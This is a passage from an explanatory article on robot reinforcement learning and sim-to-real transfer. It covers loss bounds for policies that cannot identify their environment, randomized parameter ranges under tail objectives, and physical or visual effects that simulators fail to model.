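Some loss is unavoidable for a policy that cannot tell which machine it is controlling. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) proves this for two environments that look the same but require different actions. If the wrong action loses at least δ in each, any policy without information about the environment loses at least δ/2 in one of them. For example, a heavy block might need a hard push and a light block a gentle one, with a loss of 10 points for the wrong push. A policy that pushes hard with probability $q$ loses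 an average of $10(1-q)$ points with the heavy block and $10q$ with the light one. The larger of these losses is always at least 5, so a tail objective can shift the loss from one block to the other but cannot bring both below 5.

A policy can use memory to obtain information about the machine, as the puck policy from Peng and colleagues does. Han and Feng propose estimating the environment from recent experience and adjusting the risk level to the accuracy of that estimate. The robot would start cautiously and take more risk as it learned about its own physics.

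The parameter ranges also matter more under a tail objective than under an average one. Programs usually draw each parameter independently, so some combinations may be physically implausible. A few such combinations hardly affect an average over all settings, but they can make up most of the worst 5% if they are also the hardest to control. Lee warns that training on inconsistent combinations can teach a policy the wrong behaviour, and advises engineers to choose ranges that respect the dependencies between parameters.

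### Effects missing from the simulator

On both the cart and the powertrain bench, some of the problems came from physics that the simulator did not model. The cart's model did not include wheel slip, and changing its masses or motor constants could not produce it, so no choice of α would have taught the policy to avoid slipping. The low-pass filter made the sudden voltage changes less likely without needing a model of the damage they cause.

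On the powertrain bench, the randomized policy settled slightly away from its target. Yonezawa and colleagues suspect friction in the motor, and possibly springs whose stiffness changes as they bend, neither of which the simulator included. The combined controller removed this steady error, even though nobody had measured the friction, by using the conventional controller's integral action, which keeps increasing the correction as long as an error remains.

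Sometimes the missing effect lies outside the dynamics. Chen and colleagues tested a policy that uses camera images to control a two-armed robot inserting a battery into a computer mouse. In simulation, the policy kept 95% of its nominal performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest image blur. Randomizing the dynamics parameters would not address this robot's greater sensitivity to blur, whether training maximized the average return or the worst share of returns.
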